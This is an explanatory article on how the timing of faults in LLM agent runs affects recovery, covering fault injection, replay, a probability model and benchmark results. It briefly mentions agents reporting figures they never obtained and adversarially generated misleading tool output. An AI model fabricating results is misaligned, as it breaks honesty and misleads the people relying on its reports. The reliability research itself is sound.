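# How the Timing of a Fault Affects an AI Agent's Recovery

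## Faults, recovery and the different meanings of timing

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task through a series of small actions, such as looking up a record, editing a file or filling in a web form. Something often goes wrong during a long task. For example, a web service may fail to respond, or the model may misread a number. Whether the agent still finishes depends partly on when the fault enters the task and how long it stays there. Researchers study this by introducing faults into running tasks, or by restarting agents from states that already contain one, and counting how many attempts succeed. More broadly, they want to understand error compounding, in which the risk of failure grows over a run because later steps inherit or repeat earlier errors.

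### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and its language model chooses an action. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, which feeds into the next observation. A step is one action and the environment's response, and a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Many actions are calls to external tools. The tools listed in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) include file systems, databases, command shells and APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests something from another.

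*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop computers, describes the agent's choice at step $i$ as a draw from $\pi(a_i \mid l, o_i, H_{i-1})$. Here $l$ is the user's instruction, $o_i$ is the current screenshot, $H_{i-1}$ is the history of everything the agent saw and did before, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible action $a_i$. The screenshot shows only part of the machine's state, so a wrong value saved in a closed file can affect later steps without appearing on the screen.

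Two limits affect recovery. The context window is the part of the history still available to the model when it chooses its next action. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it holds the 20 most recent screenshots. The step budget is the maximum number of steps the agent may take. A run ends when the agent declares the task finished or the budget runs out.

Suppose an agent has to order chairs for an office, and a colleague has written in a note that 14 are needed. At step 5 the agent copies the figure into a spreadsheet but types 41. It calculates the cost from that cell, emails the total to a manager for approval, and picks a supplier with enough stock. By step 30 it has an order form open with 41 in the quantity field. The job takes about 40 steps, and the agent is allowed 50. Hu and colleagues collected a similar real case, in which an agent counted nine award categories in a document that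 listed ten, and ordered nine trophies.

### Faults and recovery

A fault is anything wrong that enters a trajectory, whether an experimenter planted it or the agent made it. The mistyped 41 is the agent's own mistake. An experimenter could introduce the same wrong number by altering the tool that reads the note so that it returns 41 when the note says 14.

An explicit fault returns an error message, such as a spreadsheet program's report that a file is locked. A silent fault returns something well formed but wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024) used the word "silent" for cases such as a broken calculator that gives a false result for a correct input, with no warning. Other papers call the two kinds loud and quiet, or explicit and implicit. The distinction matters for timing because a silent fault can remain undetected for a long time. An error message is hard to mistake for a quantity, but an agent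 can pass a plausible wrong number straight into the next tool call. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long planning tasks, describes this reuse as the way silent faults contaminate later work. An explicit fault is visible when it arrives, though the agent may still respond to it badly.

Faults also differ in persistence. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) classify faults as transient or permanent, and as explicit or implicit. A retry may clear a transient fault, while a permanent one forces the agent to find another way. A silent fault in a tool differs from the silent agent failure examined in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, where the agent reports a figure it never obtained.

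The recovery rate is the share of faulted runs that still complete the task, but studies differ in which runs they count as faulted. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only those in which the fault produced a particular error, such as an invalid tool call. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects a fault into each tool call with a default probability of 20%, but in its pseudocode the software around the tool then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30, 50 and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so roughly nine in ten of those faults clear before reaching the model. Counting them as recoveries would credit the model with successes that came from the retry code.

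Studies also differ on what counts as success. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) counts a run as recovered when it ends in the same state that the same model reached without a fault, so tasks the model could never do don't count against it. Because two runs without a fault can also end differently, Kraishan measures how often they agree and uses that rate as the standard for the faulted runs.

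Fault cost is the success rate without the fault minus the success rate with it, measured from matched starting points. Suppose the chair-ordering agent starts from the state just before step 5 and finishes correctly in 70 of 100 runs without the fault, and in 50 of 100 runs with the wrong figure already in the cell. The recovery rate is 50% and the fault cost is 20 points. Suppose that from just before step 30 it finishes correctly in 90 of 100 runs without a fault and 60 of 100 with one. The late fault has a higher recovery rate, 60%, but also a higher fault cost, 30 points, so the two measures can give different answers about which fault is worse. An agent that starts late has less left to do and fewer chances to fail for unrelated reasons, and this alone raises the recovery rate for late faults.

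Noticing the fault is only part of recovery. If the agent rereads the note at step 30 and corrects the spreadsheet, the manager still has an email with the wrong total. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of planted faults in airline and retail tasks, distinguishes between no longer endorsing a false value and undoing the actions based on it.

### Four clocks

"Early" and "late" can have at least four meanings. Three of them describe fault position, which is how far into the trajectory the fault occurs. The simplest measure of position is the absolute step. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, groups errors by the number of steps before them. Position can also be measured as the share of the task completed. Step 5 is an eighth of the way through the chair order, but it would be past the middle of an eight-step task.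 Finally, position can mean the stage of the task, such as gathering facts, preparing an order or submitting it. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarse version with early, middle and late stages.

These measures of timing can easily differ. Kraishan set each fault to fire at or after a step number equal to half the number of user messages in the task. Because an agent may make several tool calls for one message, that step can come before the task's midpoint. The median fault fired at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median length of 7 calls.

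The fourth clock counts the steps since the fault, so it needs a starting point. Hu and colleagues start it at the root-cause step, where the agent makes the error that later ruins the task. They define this step as the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which the task was still solvable. Lim and colleagues start it at the first error, the earliest step that fails to advance the task. If the chair-ordering agent had clicked a dead button at step 2, clicked it again at step 3 and then moved on, Lim and colleagues would start the clock at step 3, and Hu and colleagues would start it at step 5.

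Measuring timing also requires an end point. Takeover depth is the number of steps taken after the root-cause step before the experimenter puts the tested agent in charge. Hu and colleagues also record the error horizon, which runs from the root cause to the first step where the error becomes explicit in the trajectory. Two other possible end points, which He and colleagues mark, are the first action or message that depends on the affected fact, correctly or not, and the arrival of evidence that contradicts the fault. In the chair order, the first such use is the cost calculation, a few steps after the typing error, and the evidence arrives when the agent reopens the note.

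The fault in the chair order could occur early or late. In the first version, the agent mistypes the figure at step 5 and discovers the error at step 30, when it reopens the note to find the delivery address. In the second, the spreadsheet is right, but the agent types 41 into the order form at step 30, and the next screen shows a total above the amount the manager approved.

| Clock | Fault at step 5, discovered at step 30 | Fault at step 30, discovered at once |
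|---|---|---|
| Absolute step of the fault | 5 | 30 |
| Share of the 40-step task | 12.5% | 75% |
| Stage of the task | Copying the figure | Filling in the order form |
| Steps from fault to discovery | 25 | 1 at most |

In both cases the agent discovers the fault at about the same point, with some 20 steps of budget left. The late slip requires it only to retype one number, but after the early one it has to correct the cell, recalculate the cost, write to the manager again, reconsider the supplier and change the form. It also has to work out where the 41 came from, and its window of 20 screenshots covers only steps 11 to 30. The gap between the success rates in the two cases would therefore measure the age of the fault at least as much as its position.

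### What changes as the clock runs

Four conditions change as a run proceeds. The history gets longer, so evidence about an old step may drop out of the context window. More work comes to depend on the fault, as the cost, the email and the choice of supplier did. The remaining step budget shrinks from 45 steps after step 5 to 20 after step 30. The agent also becomes more committed to its plan. By step 30 it has an approved total and a half-filled form, and most of the history in its context points towards submitting the order.

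An experimenter who changes only the fault's position changes all four at once. Suppose the same wrong figure enters at step 5 in some runs and at step 30 in others. When the fault comes later, the agent has a longer history, a smaller remaining budget and a firmer plan, all of which should make repair harder. But fewer steps remain that could build on the fault, which should make repair easier. This reasoning doesn't show which effect is larger, and published results disagree on the worst moment for a fault.

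An experiment has to hold some of these conditions constant to tell them apart. Hu and colleagues allow up to 100 further steps at every takeover depth, so the budget stays the same as the error ages. Lim and colleagues allow only what is left of the original budget. If the total is $H$ steps and the error occurs at step $t$, the agent has $H - t$ steps to repair the damage and finish, so a later error leaves fewer steps. Such details determine what a result means, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery must state its conditions, including fault timing. It adds that a final pass-or-fail label does not record when a run became unrecoverable.

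### Live injection and replay

In live injection, the agent starts the task from the beginning, and the experimenter's software alters something during the run, usually in the layer between the agent and its tools. The experimenter can therefore control the kind of fault and how the tools behave afterwards. Kraishan's software injects one fault per run and lets later calls work normally, so that recovery is always possible. Wang and colleagues use the same frozen disturbance generator for every agent they test and require that each task remain solvable.

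The position of a live fault is harder to control. Some studies leave it to chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies a fault probability $\lambda$ at every eligible tool step. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one fault in $n$ such steps is $1 - (1 - \lambda)^n$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30, so longer tasks tend to have more faults as well as later ones. The study uses the same random seeds for each method it compares, which matches the fault conditions across methods but doesn't remove the link between task length and faults. Even when a study chooses the position, the fault may occur later. Two of Kraishan's four fault types affect one particular tool and can't occur until the agent calls it. They occurred at a median of step 5, against step 2 for the other two,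 so differences in recovery between the two pairs may partly reflect timing.

In a live run, the agent's own actions also determine when it can discover the fault. In an example from He and colleagues, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. In one run, the agent rereads the reservation before telling the customer that the change went through, while in another it does so only afterwards. The same fault occurs at the same point in both runs, but the agent sees the contradicting evidence at different times.

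Replay begins with a recording of a failed run. Hu and colleagues restore the machine's initial state, repeat the recorded actions up to a chosen step, and check that the result matches the recording. They then let the tested agent take over, presenting the recorded history as its own and giving no warning of an error. The method relies on the same actions always leading to the same state, so Hu and colleagues switch off features such as automatic updates. Lim and colleagues found that phones behaved less consistently, and had to load a saved image of the device in 15 of their 80 human-checked cases.

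Replay holds the state, the history and the error fixed, so that several agents can face the same situation. Lim and colleagues restore the phone to just before the first error and to just after it. The fault cost is the difference in success between these two starting points. It is also the gain from rewinding, which means returning the agent to the state before its error and letting it try again.

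Researchers who replay runs can choose the takeover depth, but the recording fixes the fault's position. Faults at step 5 may therefore involve different kinds of tasks and mistakes than faults at step 30. The set of cases can also change with takeover depth. Hu and colleagues leave out a depth if the recording ends before it or if the error has become explicit by then, which gives them 602 test states at depth 0 and 231 at depth 25. The errors tested at the greatest depth are therefore ones that stayed hidden for a long time.

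## What a simple probability model predicts about early and late faults

As a run proceeds, its history grows, more work depends on earlier steps, the remaining budget shrinks and the plan becomes firmer. These changes happen together, but a small probability model lets us examine them one at a time. In the model, a run is either clean, contaminated by a fault, or failed beyond repair. The rates are invented, so the results below show only which assumptions lead to which pattern and are not measurements of any agent.

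### One fault with m steps left

Suppose a fault has just entered a run that has $m$ steps of budget left. At each of those steps the agent repairs the fault with probability $r$, ruins the task for good with probability $b$, or carries on with the fault in place. To make the repair at exactly the $k$-th step, it must first carry on for $k-1$ steps, which has probability $r(1-r-b)^{k-1}$. Adding these up from $k=1$ to $k=m$ gives the chance of repair by the end:

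$$P(m) = \frac{r}{r+b}\left[1-(1-r-b)^m\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that repair comes before ruin when time is unlimited. The bracket is the chance that either happens within $m$ steps.

With $r = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, the chance of repair is about 0.35 when 2 steps remain, 0.61 when 5 remain and 0.80 when 20 remain. Late faults are less likely to be repaired because the agent has fewer steps left, even though it is equally good at spotting and fixing them. This effect is mostly limited to the last dozen steps, since with 12 steps left the chance is already 0.77, close to its ceiling of 0.80. In a 50-step run, a fault at step 5 would be almost exactly as likely to be repaired as one at step 30.

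### Whether the rates stay constant

The same curve appears in research on models that revise their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after $t$ rounds of revision as $Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0)$, where $Upp$ is the accuracy ceiling and $\alpha$ is the share of the gap to that ceiling that remains after each round. If the first answer is always wrong, this becomes $Upp(1-\alpha^t)$, which has the form of $P(m)$. They estimated the parameters from a single round, and the predicted curves closely followed the models' measured accuracy over five rounds. However, each round showed the model only its previous answer, whereas an agent accumulates a history that could change the rates.

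Recorded agent runs don't fit a single constant recovery rate. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,403 annotated errors in 1,259 runs, and agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest desktop recovery took 78. Under a constant rate, a median of two steps means that agents resolve at least 29% of the remaining faults at every step, so the chance of a fault remaining after 77 steps is below one in 100 billion. Either some errors are much harder than others and the easy ones disappear first, or each error becomes harder to fix as it ages. The recovery times alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

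*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) formally tests whether a chain of states describes an agent's recorded runs. Its software fits the chain to some of the runs, checks whether the previous state still helps predict the next one once the current state is known, and compares the predicted time to success with the times in runs held out from the fit. The fitted chains passed on all seven sets of runs, but these were controlled test sets, and the method has not yet been tried on the raw records of standard agent benchmarks.

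The scoring rule can also hide repairs. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, use a chain like the one above, with separate repair rates for explicit and silent errors. They first scored every tool call against a fixed list of correct values. After an error, the agent could no longer work out the next value on the list, so even a sensible continuation counted as wrong. None of 580 contaminated steps returned to the expected path, but the count would have been about zero even if the agents had regularly corrected themselves. A value of $r$ estimated from such data would reflect the scoring rule rather than how often the agents repaired errors.

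### When evidence disappears or repair takes longer

To repair a wrong value, an agent usually needs the observation that shows it is wrong, but that observation may have left the context window. Many systems also compress old history into a summary. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps its conclusion about what caused a bug but loses the file contents behind it. When a later test contradicts the conclusion, the agent cannot check where it went wrong. In a case from *Slipstream* (2026), a summary left out the correct one of three candidate answers, and the agent never recovered it.

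The simplest way to model this is to set $r$ to zero once the fault is $W$ steps old. The smaller of $m$ and $W$ then replaces $m$ in the formula. If $W = 5$, the chance of repair stays at 0.61 however early the fault occurs. Early faults lose their advantage over those in the middle but are no less likely to be repaired. Zero is also too pessimistic for many tasks. The agent ordering chairs, for example, can reopen the note.

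Repair may also take more than one step. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats each step as dependent on all the steps before it, so changing one means rerunning every later step. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that takes less work because it traces which steps used the bad information and replays only those that matter to the answer, although it can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent. Suppose the agent must redo one step for every step since the fault. A fault discovered after $k$ steps then needs $2k$ steps in total, which halves the time available for discovering it. The chance of repair falls to 0.35 with 5 steps left but only to 0.75 with 20 left. Any further mistakes during the repair would lower these chances.

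Neither change makes early faults worse than late ones. The same is true whenever the chance and length of repair depend only on the fault's age. An early fault then has every opportunity for repair that a late one has, plus more afterwards, so its chance of being repaired by the end can't be lower.

The order reverses, and later faults become easier to repair, if the task determines when the agent discovers the fault. In the chair order, the agent reopens the note at step 30 because it needs the delivery address, regardless of when it made the mistake. It then has 20 steps of budget and 10 steps of ordinary work left, so it can spend 10 on repair. If half the steps since the fault depend on it, a fault from step 5 requires 12 or 13 steps of rework, which is too many, while one from step 20 requires only 5. The window of 20 screenshots also makes the later fault easier to repair, because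 at step 30 it still includes step 20 but no longer includes step 5.

An early fault also has more time to cause permanent damage before a fixed check. Suppose the agent can't notice a fault until a check just before submission, and always repairs it then. If each step has probability $b$ of causing irreversible damage, the agent recovers from a fault made $m$ steps before the check with probability $(1-b)^m$. With $b = 0.05$, that is 0.90 for a fault 2 steps before the check and 0.36 for one 20 steps before it. A fault made after the check goes unnoticed because no later check remains. A task with one check partway through can therefore be vulnerable to both early and late faults.

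### When nobody notices until the value is used

A silent fault may give the agent no reason to act until a later step uses the wrong value. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated 91.3% of explicit faults as problems, but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so the 58.8% may include cases where the agent would have reported a problem anyway.

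The model can include this delay by leaving the wrong value unused at first and giving each step a probability $u$ of picking it up. Repair and ruin become possible only on later steps. The effect of fault timing then depends on whether a value that no step ever uses can still spoil the task. A wrong quantity in the final order form does spoil it, and in such cases late faults are even worse than in the basic model because they leave no time to discover or repair the error.

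A wrong number in a scratch file does no harm if nobody opens the file again. If a fault does harm only when the agent later uses it, a very late fault is fairly safe because the agent probably won't use it, and a very early one is fairly safe because there is time to repair it. The worst time for a fault is between the two. Noorain and colleagues observed that an error on the last step of a chain has no later steps to affect, which matches the explanation for late faults.

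With $u = 0.20$ and the earlier values of $r$ and $b$, the worst point for a fault is 5 steps before the end. Halving all three rates moves it to 11 steps before the end. This distance doesn't depend on the task's length, so 5 steps before the end is the midpoint of a 10-step task but very late in a 40-step one. Two experiments could therefore give different results on whether "middle" faults are worst just because their tasks differ in length.

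Using the value may not expose the fault either. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes agents whose later calculations are done correctly but start from an earlier wrong result. *RITE* (2026), a study of silent tool errors in online shopping tasks, divides repair into three stages: suspecting the value, fetching it again and carrying the correction through to the end. Agents can fail at any stage, and if they succeed at the three stages 60%, 60% and 55% of the time, they complete the whole repair only about 20% of the time.

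The table gives the chance that the task survives the fault under each assumption, with $r = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$ except in rows with different values.

| Assumption | 2 steps left | 5 steps left | 20 steps left | Worst time for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rates | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.80 | Late |
| Evidence disappears after 5 steps | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | Late, with no difference beyond 5 steps |
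| One step of rework for each step of delay | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.75 | Late |
| Unnoticed until used; harmful even if unused | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.76 | Late, with a steeper drop |
| Unnoticed until used; harmless if unused | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.78 | About 5 steps before the end |
| Noticed only at a final check | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.36 | Early |

Late faults do worst in four of the six rows, but for different reasons, so we can't infer the cause from a measured curve alone. A real task can also combine several rows.

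### The survivor effect

The model so far includes only the planted fault, but real runs also fail for other reasons, which distorts comparisons between early and late faults. Suppose every step carries a 2% chance of an unrelated failure. A 50-step run then succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. A run that has already completed 40 steps without a failure has ten left, so its chance of success is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. For convenience, these figures assume that steps fail independently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this assumption a useful null model and not a confirmed law.

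Suppose a fault ruins 30% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, regardless of when it occurs. Then 28% of runs succeed after a fault at step 5, compared with 57% after a fault at step 40. The raw success rate makes the late fault look far less harmful, although both ruin the same share, because runs that reach step 40 have already completed most of the task without failing.

Medical researchers deal with the same problem by calculating conditional survival, the chance of surviving a further period given survival so far. In *Conditional survival analysis and real-time prognosis prediction*, a study of colon cancer patients, the chance of living five years after surgery was 60.2% at the time of the operation. For patients who had already lived four years and needed to live only one more, it was 91.4%.

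For agents, the clean runs used to calculate the fault cost play this role, but they don't make the two faults comparable. In the example above, the fault cost is 12 percentage points at step 5 and 25 at step 40, because more of the late runs would have succeeded without the fault, so the fault could make more of them fail. Dividing the faulted success rate by the clean one gives 70% in both cases.

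*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has an appendix with a three-state model, which makes this easier to see because it allows new errors. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$ at each step. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$ and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed. Setting $q$ to zero and starting in the contaminated state gives the formula for $P(m)$.

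Their example uses $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$ over 100 steps. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance that the run hasn't failed from about 0.1 to 0.6, and the chance that it ends clean from about 0.05 to 0.6. Multiplying out the transitions confirms these figures, which the researchers label "Computed illustrations, not empirical results". They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on $r$, but their example varies only $r$. If $b$ were zero, no run would fail, whatever the value of $r$.

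With the same rates and $r = 0.25$, raw success and fault cost can diverge. The next table gives the chance of ending clean from each starting state.

| Steps left | Start clean | Start contaminated | Fault cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

A planted fault with 100 steps left reduces the chance of success less than one with 20 steps left, even though the agent succeeds less often after it (49% against 71%). The extra failures come from new errors during the longer run, which would have occurred even without the planted fault.

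The clean runs used for comparison must come from the same tasks as the faulted runs, and preferably from the same saved state. Matching only the step isn't enough if the tasks differ. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk per step and half carry 3%. By step 40, the easier tasks make up 69% of the runs that are still clean, so faults planted at that step fall mostly on easy tasks. *RITE* gives agents the same history up to the decision and varies only whether the last tool result is correct, silently wrong or an explicit failure. Even fault-free runs can disagree with each other. Kraishan's agreed only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% there would indicate very little damage.

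## Faults planted early, midway and late in running tasks

In the probability model, the most harmful faults can be early ones, late ones or those a few steps before the end, depending on the assumptions. Wang and colleagues ran experiments in which they disturbed agents early, midway or late in a task. Disturbances in the middle did the most damage for most of the AI models they tested. In experiments on written chains of reasoning, however, errors in the last step did the most harm.

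### Noise in three stages of a task

Wang and colleagues call their disturbances noise. They searched logs of conversations between users and agents for problems that were common and harmful. Some came from users, who gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant detail, changed the subject or tested the agent's limits. Others came from tools, which failed, returned incomplete records, gave wrong facts or surrounded the useful result with irrelevant or misleading text.

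The benchmark mixes explicit and silent faults. In one example, an agent looks up the baggage allowance for an airline reservation. The tool normally returns an economy ticket with one bag. In one noisy version, it returns an error saying the service is unavailable. In another, it returns a first-class ticket with three bags. In a third, it returns the correct allowance but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.

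A language model generates the noise. Wang and colleagues keep the model itself fixed and search for the instruction prompt, $\theta$, that most reduces the performance of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}\big(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}\big(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)\big) = 1$$

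Here $x$ is the user message or tool result that the agent would normally receive, $\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)$ is the disturbed version, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ measures how much worse the reference agent $A_{\text{ref}}$ performs. The condition on the right requires the task to remain solvable. Because the search looks for damaging noise, the faults in these results are harder than a random sample of everyday ones.

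Wang and colleagues drew tasks from two benchmarks of multi-turn service tasks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and from two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They used a quarter of the tasks from each service scenario and 500 of the questions, and ran every task four times. Across 24 models, noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Tool noise did more harm than user noise. On τ²-bench, for example, GPT-5.2 completed 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise.

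Their main measure is the average success rate over the four trials, which gives an agent credit for correcting itself. They also define a stricter score that requires a correct result and a valid action at every step. An agent that relied on the three-bag allowance for one step and then looked it up again would fail on the stricter score, which therefore can't measure recovery.

Wang and colleagues divided each run into early, middle and late stages and compared the effects of noise in each. They tested the Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat model families, and four more families in an appendix. Noise in the middle stage did the most damage in most of the models. Wang and colleagues present the stage results only as charts without printed values, and they don't specify where one stage ends and the next begins or how many tool calls each contains.

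The sample size also limits how confidently the stages can be compared. The fault-free airline scores are all multiples of 1/48, which is consistent with 12 tasks run four times each. With 48 runs and a success rate between 60 and 70%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. If the stage comparison also used 48 runs per stage, two stages in the airline tasks would have to differ by nearly 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling the scenarios or comparing the same tasks at each stage would lower that threshold.

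The fault-free baselines also differ between sets of results. Qwen3-Max completed 27.0% of fault-free delivery tasks in the results on user noise, but 47.5% in the results on tool noise. For o3, the figures are 39.0% and 53.7%. Each figure has a standard deviation of less than 3 points, so variation between trials doesn't seem to explain the gap. A stage effect of similar size could therefore come from a shift in the baseline, unless all three stages share one set of fault-free runs.

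The same pattern appeared in several model families, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the families all faced the same tasks and the same noise generator, so any peculiarity of either would affect them all. Wang and colleagues suggest that sensitivity midway through a task is inherent in how agents carry out tasks, but their results could also be explained by a property of these particular tasks.

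### Possible reasons for a vulnerable middle

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. Early in a task, the agent is still uncertain about its environment and reasons cautiously. By the middle, it has enough context to decide confidently, so it tends to accept noise as reliable information. Late in the task, few choices remain, which limits how far a false signal can lead it astray.

Fifty runs sampled across six scenarios provide some evidence of how an agent's uncertainty changes. The measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible outputs and low when it strongly favours one. For probabilities $p_i$, entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. In clean runs, it fell as the task progressed. User noise made it very high at the first step, while tool noise kept it relatively high from the middle of the run to the end.

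The decline in entropy during clean runs fits the first half of the explanation, since agents do become more certain between the early and middle stages. But they are even more certain at the end, so if confidence alone made an agent vulnerable, late noise would do the most damage. The explanation therefore depends on the claim that late choices are more constrained, which the entropy measurements don't test separately.

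The effect of tool noise also fits this account poorly. An agent that accepted a false result should stay confident, yet entropy remained high in the runs with tool noise. Perhaps the agents noticed that something was wrong but couldn't resolve it. However, these measurements compare different kinds of noise rather than the same noise at different stages, so they can't establish whether the account is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy analysis shows correlations and gives limited insight into causes.

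A simpler possibility is that the middle stage contains more tool calls. A service conversation often begins with questions to the customer and ends with a confirmation, which would leave most of the lookups and changes in between. Suppose noise can affect every call in the chosen stage, and each noisy call has a 5% chance of ruining the task. If the early and late stages have two calls each and the middle has five, the chance of ruin is about 10% in the early and late stages but 23% in the middle, even though the agent is equally vulnerable at every call. Planting one fault per run, whatever the stage, would remove this difference.

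The stages may also contain different kinds of calls. A false reservation record is dangerous just before the agent changes the reservation, but if it arrives afterwards, while the agent is writing a closing message, the reservation will already be correct. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it reports without changing the state of the environment. A benchmark that scores the final state would then count many late faults as harmless.

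This result is close to that of the probability model in the version where a wrong value is harmless until a later step uses it. In short tasks, that version also made the middle the worst time for a fault. But it applies only to silent faults, and the most damaging tool noise in AgentNoiseBench was the failed call, which is explicit. Separate results by stage for failed calls and wrong facts would show whether the delay before use is responsible. If failed calls also do the most damage in the middle, something other than that delay must be the cause.

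### The same percentage at different stages of the work

An experimenter has to know how long a run will be to plant a fault halfway through it. When the fault is injected live, the run's length varies between agents and isn't known until the agent finishes. The experimenter can estimate the length from a reference solution or an earlier run, but the fault may then land at the right percentage only on average, and at a different point in the work each time.

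*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents tasks in which the user revises the request partway through. For example, a user might ask for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles and later insist on a nonstop one. These revisions are not faults, but they raise the same question of when to introduce them. *DYNAREV* tied each revision to a milestone, a stage that any successful run must reach. In the flight example, the agent reaches the milestone when it has completed its first search and seen the results.

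They then calculated where the first milestone fell as a share of the run. For task $i$ and agent $a$ the share is

$$r_{i,a} = \min\left(\frac{t_{i,a}}{L_{i,a}},\ 1\right)$$

where $t_{i,a}$ is the step at which the revision arrived and $L_{i,a}$ is the number of steps the agent took in a run with only the original request. The average was 56.8%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. An experimenter who always intervened at 57% would therefore often be well before or well after the milestone.

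Agents working on the same task also differed in how far into their runs they reached the milestone. The median gap between the earliest and latest agents was 36.4 percentage points of run length, and the gap exceeded 40 points in 46.7% of tasks. If early, middle and late meant equal thirds of a run, some agents would reach the same milestone in different stages in at least half of these tasks, because the gap would be longer than a stage.

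Differences between agents explain only part of this variation. The milestone and the run length came from separate runs, and the same agent can take routes of different lengths on two attempts. A language model also judged when the agent had reached each milestone, and may have triggered some revisions too early or too late. But the same uncertainties would affect an experiment that tried to place faults by percentage.

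Absolute step numbers have the same weakness. Across the full set of tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 24.9 steps and Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 50.9, so step 20 is about 80% of the way through an average run for the first agent and 39% for the second.

For the chair order, a milestone might be the first time the agent opens the order form. A fault planted there would reach every agent at the same stage of the work, but not with the same number of steps left. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that opens the form at step 15 has 35 left, while one that opens it at step 30 has 20 left and a longer history in its context window. An experimenter can easily match either the stage or the remaining steps, but matching both requires adjusting the step limit for each run.

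### When fault type and timing change together

Kraishan's experiment placed faults in 24 multi-step tasks, such as file management, share trading and travel booking, and tested six models in 1,920 trials. The faults were meant to occur in the middle of the conversation, but 42.1% occurred at step 1 or 2.

The timing also depended on the type of fault, because a missing tool or renamed parameter could take effect only when the agent called the affected tool. Kraishan chose that tool from the reference solution, but in more than a quarter of these trials the agent never called it.

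| Fault | Median step at which it fired | Trials in which it fired | Recovery rate | Extra steps compared with clean runs | Trials that reached the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 2 | 99% | 59.6% | 0.53 | 24.8% |
| Corrupted value | 2 | 97% | 60.4% | 0.56 | 25.9% |
| Missing tool | 5 | 71% | 39.9% | 1.47 | 29.3% |
| Renamed parameter | 5 | 74% | 59.2% | 1.85 | 31.7% |

Missing tools account for nearly all of the difference in recovery between the earlier and later faults. The combined recovery rate was 60.0% for the two faults with a median of step 2 and 49.7% for the two with a median of step 5. Ignoring the type of fault would make this ten-point gap look like an effect of timing. Agents recovered from renamed parameters about as often as from timeouts, even though the renamed parameters usually came later.

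That doesn't rule out an effect of timing. A renamed parameter might be easier to handle than a timeout at the same step, but the fact that it came later might cancel that advantage. The table can't separate the effect of fault type from that of timing because no fault type was spread evenly over early and late steps.

The extra steps are just as hard to interpret. Agents took one or two more steps than usual after a missing tool or a renamed parameter, but only about half a step more after the other two faults. Kraishan attributes this to the need to rebuild the plan. The later faults also left fewer of the 15 allowed calls, with ten remaining after step 5 and 13 after step 2. Either factor could explain why these trials reached the limit more often.

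When two types of fault fired at the same median step, timing is unlikely to explain the difference in how agents handled them. Timeouts and corrupted values both fired at a median of step 2, but agents treated timeouts as problems in 91.6% of trials and corrupted values in 58.8%. Kraishan calls this comparison the cleanest contrast between explicit and silent faults. Missing tools and renamed parameters also share a median firing step, so the gap of nearly 20 points in their recovery rates probably reflects the type of fault.

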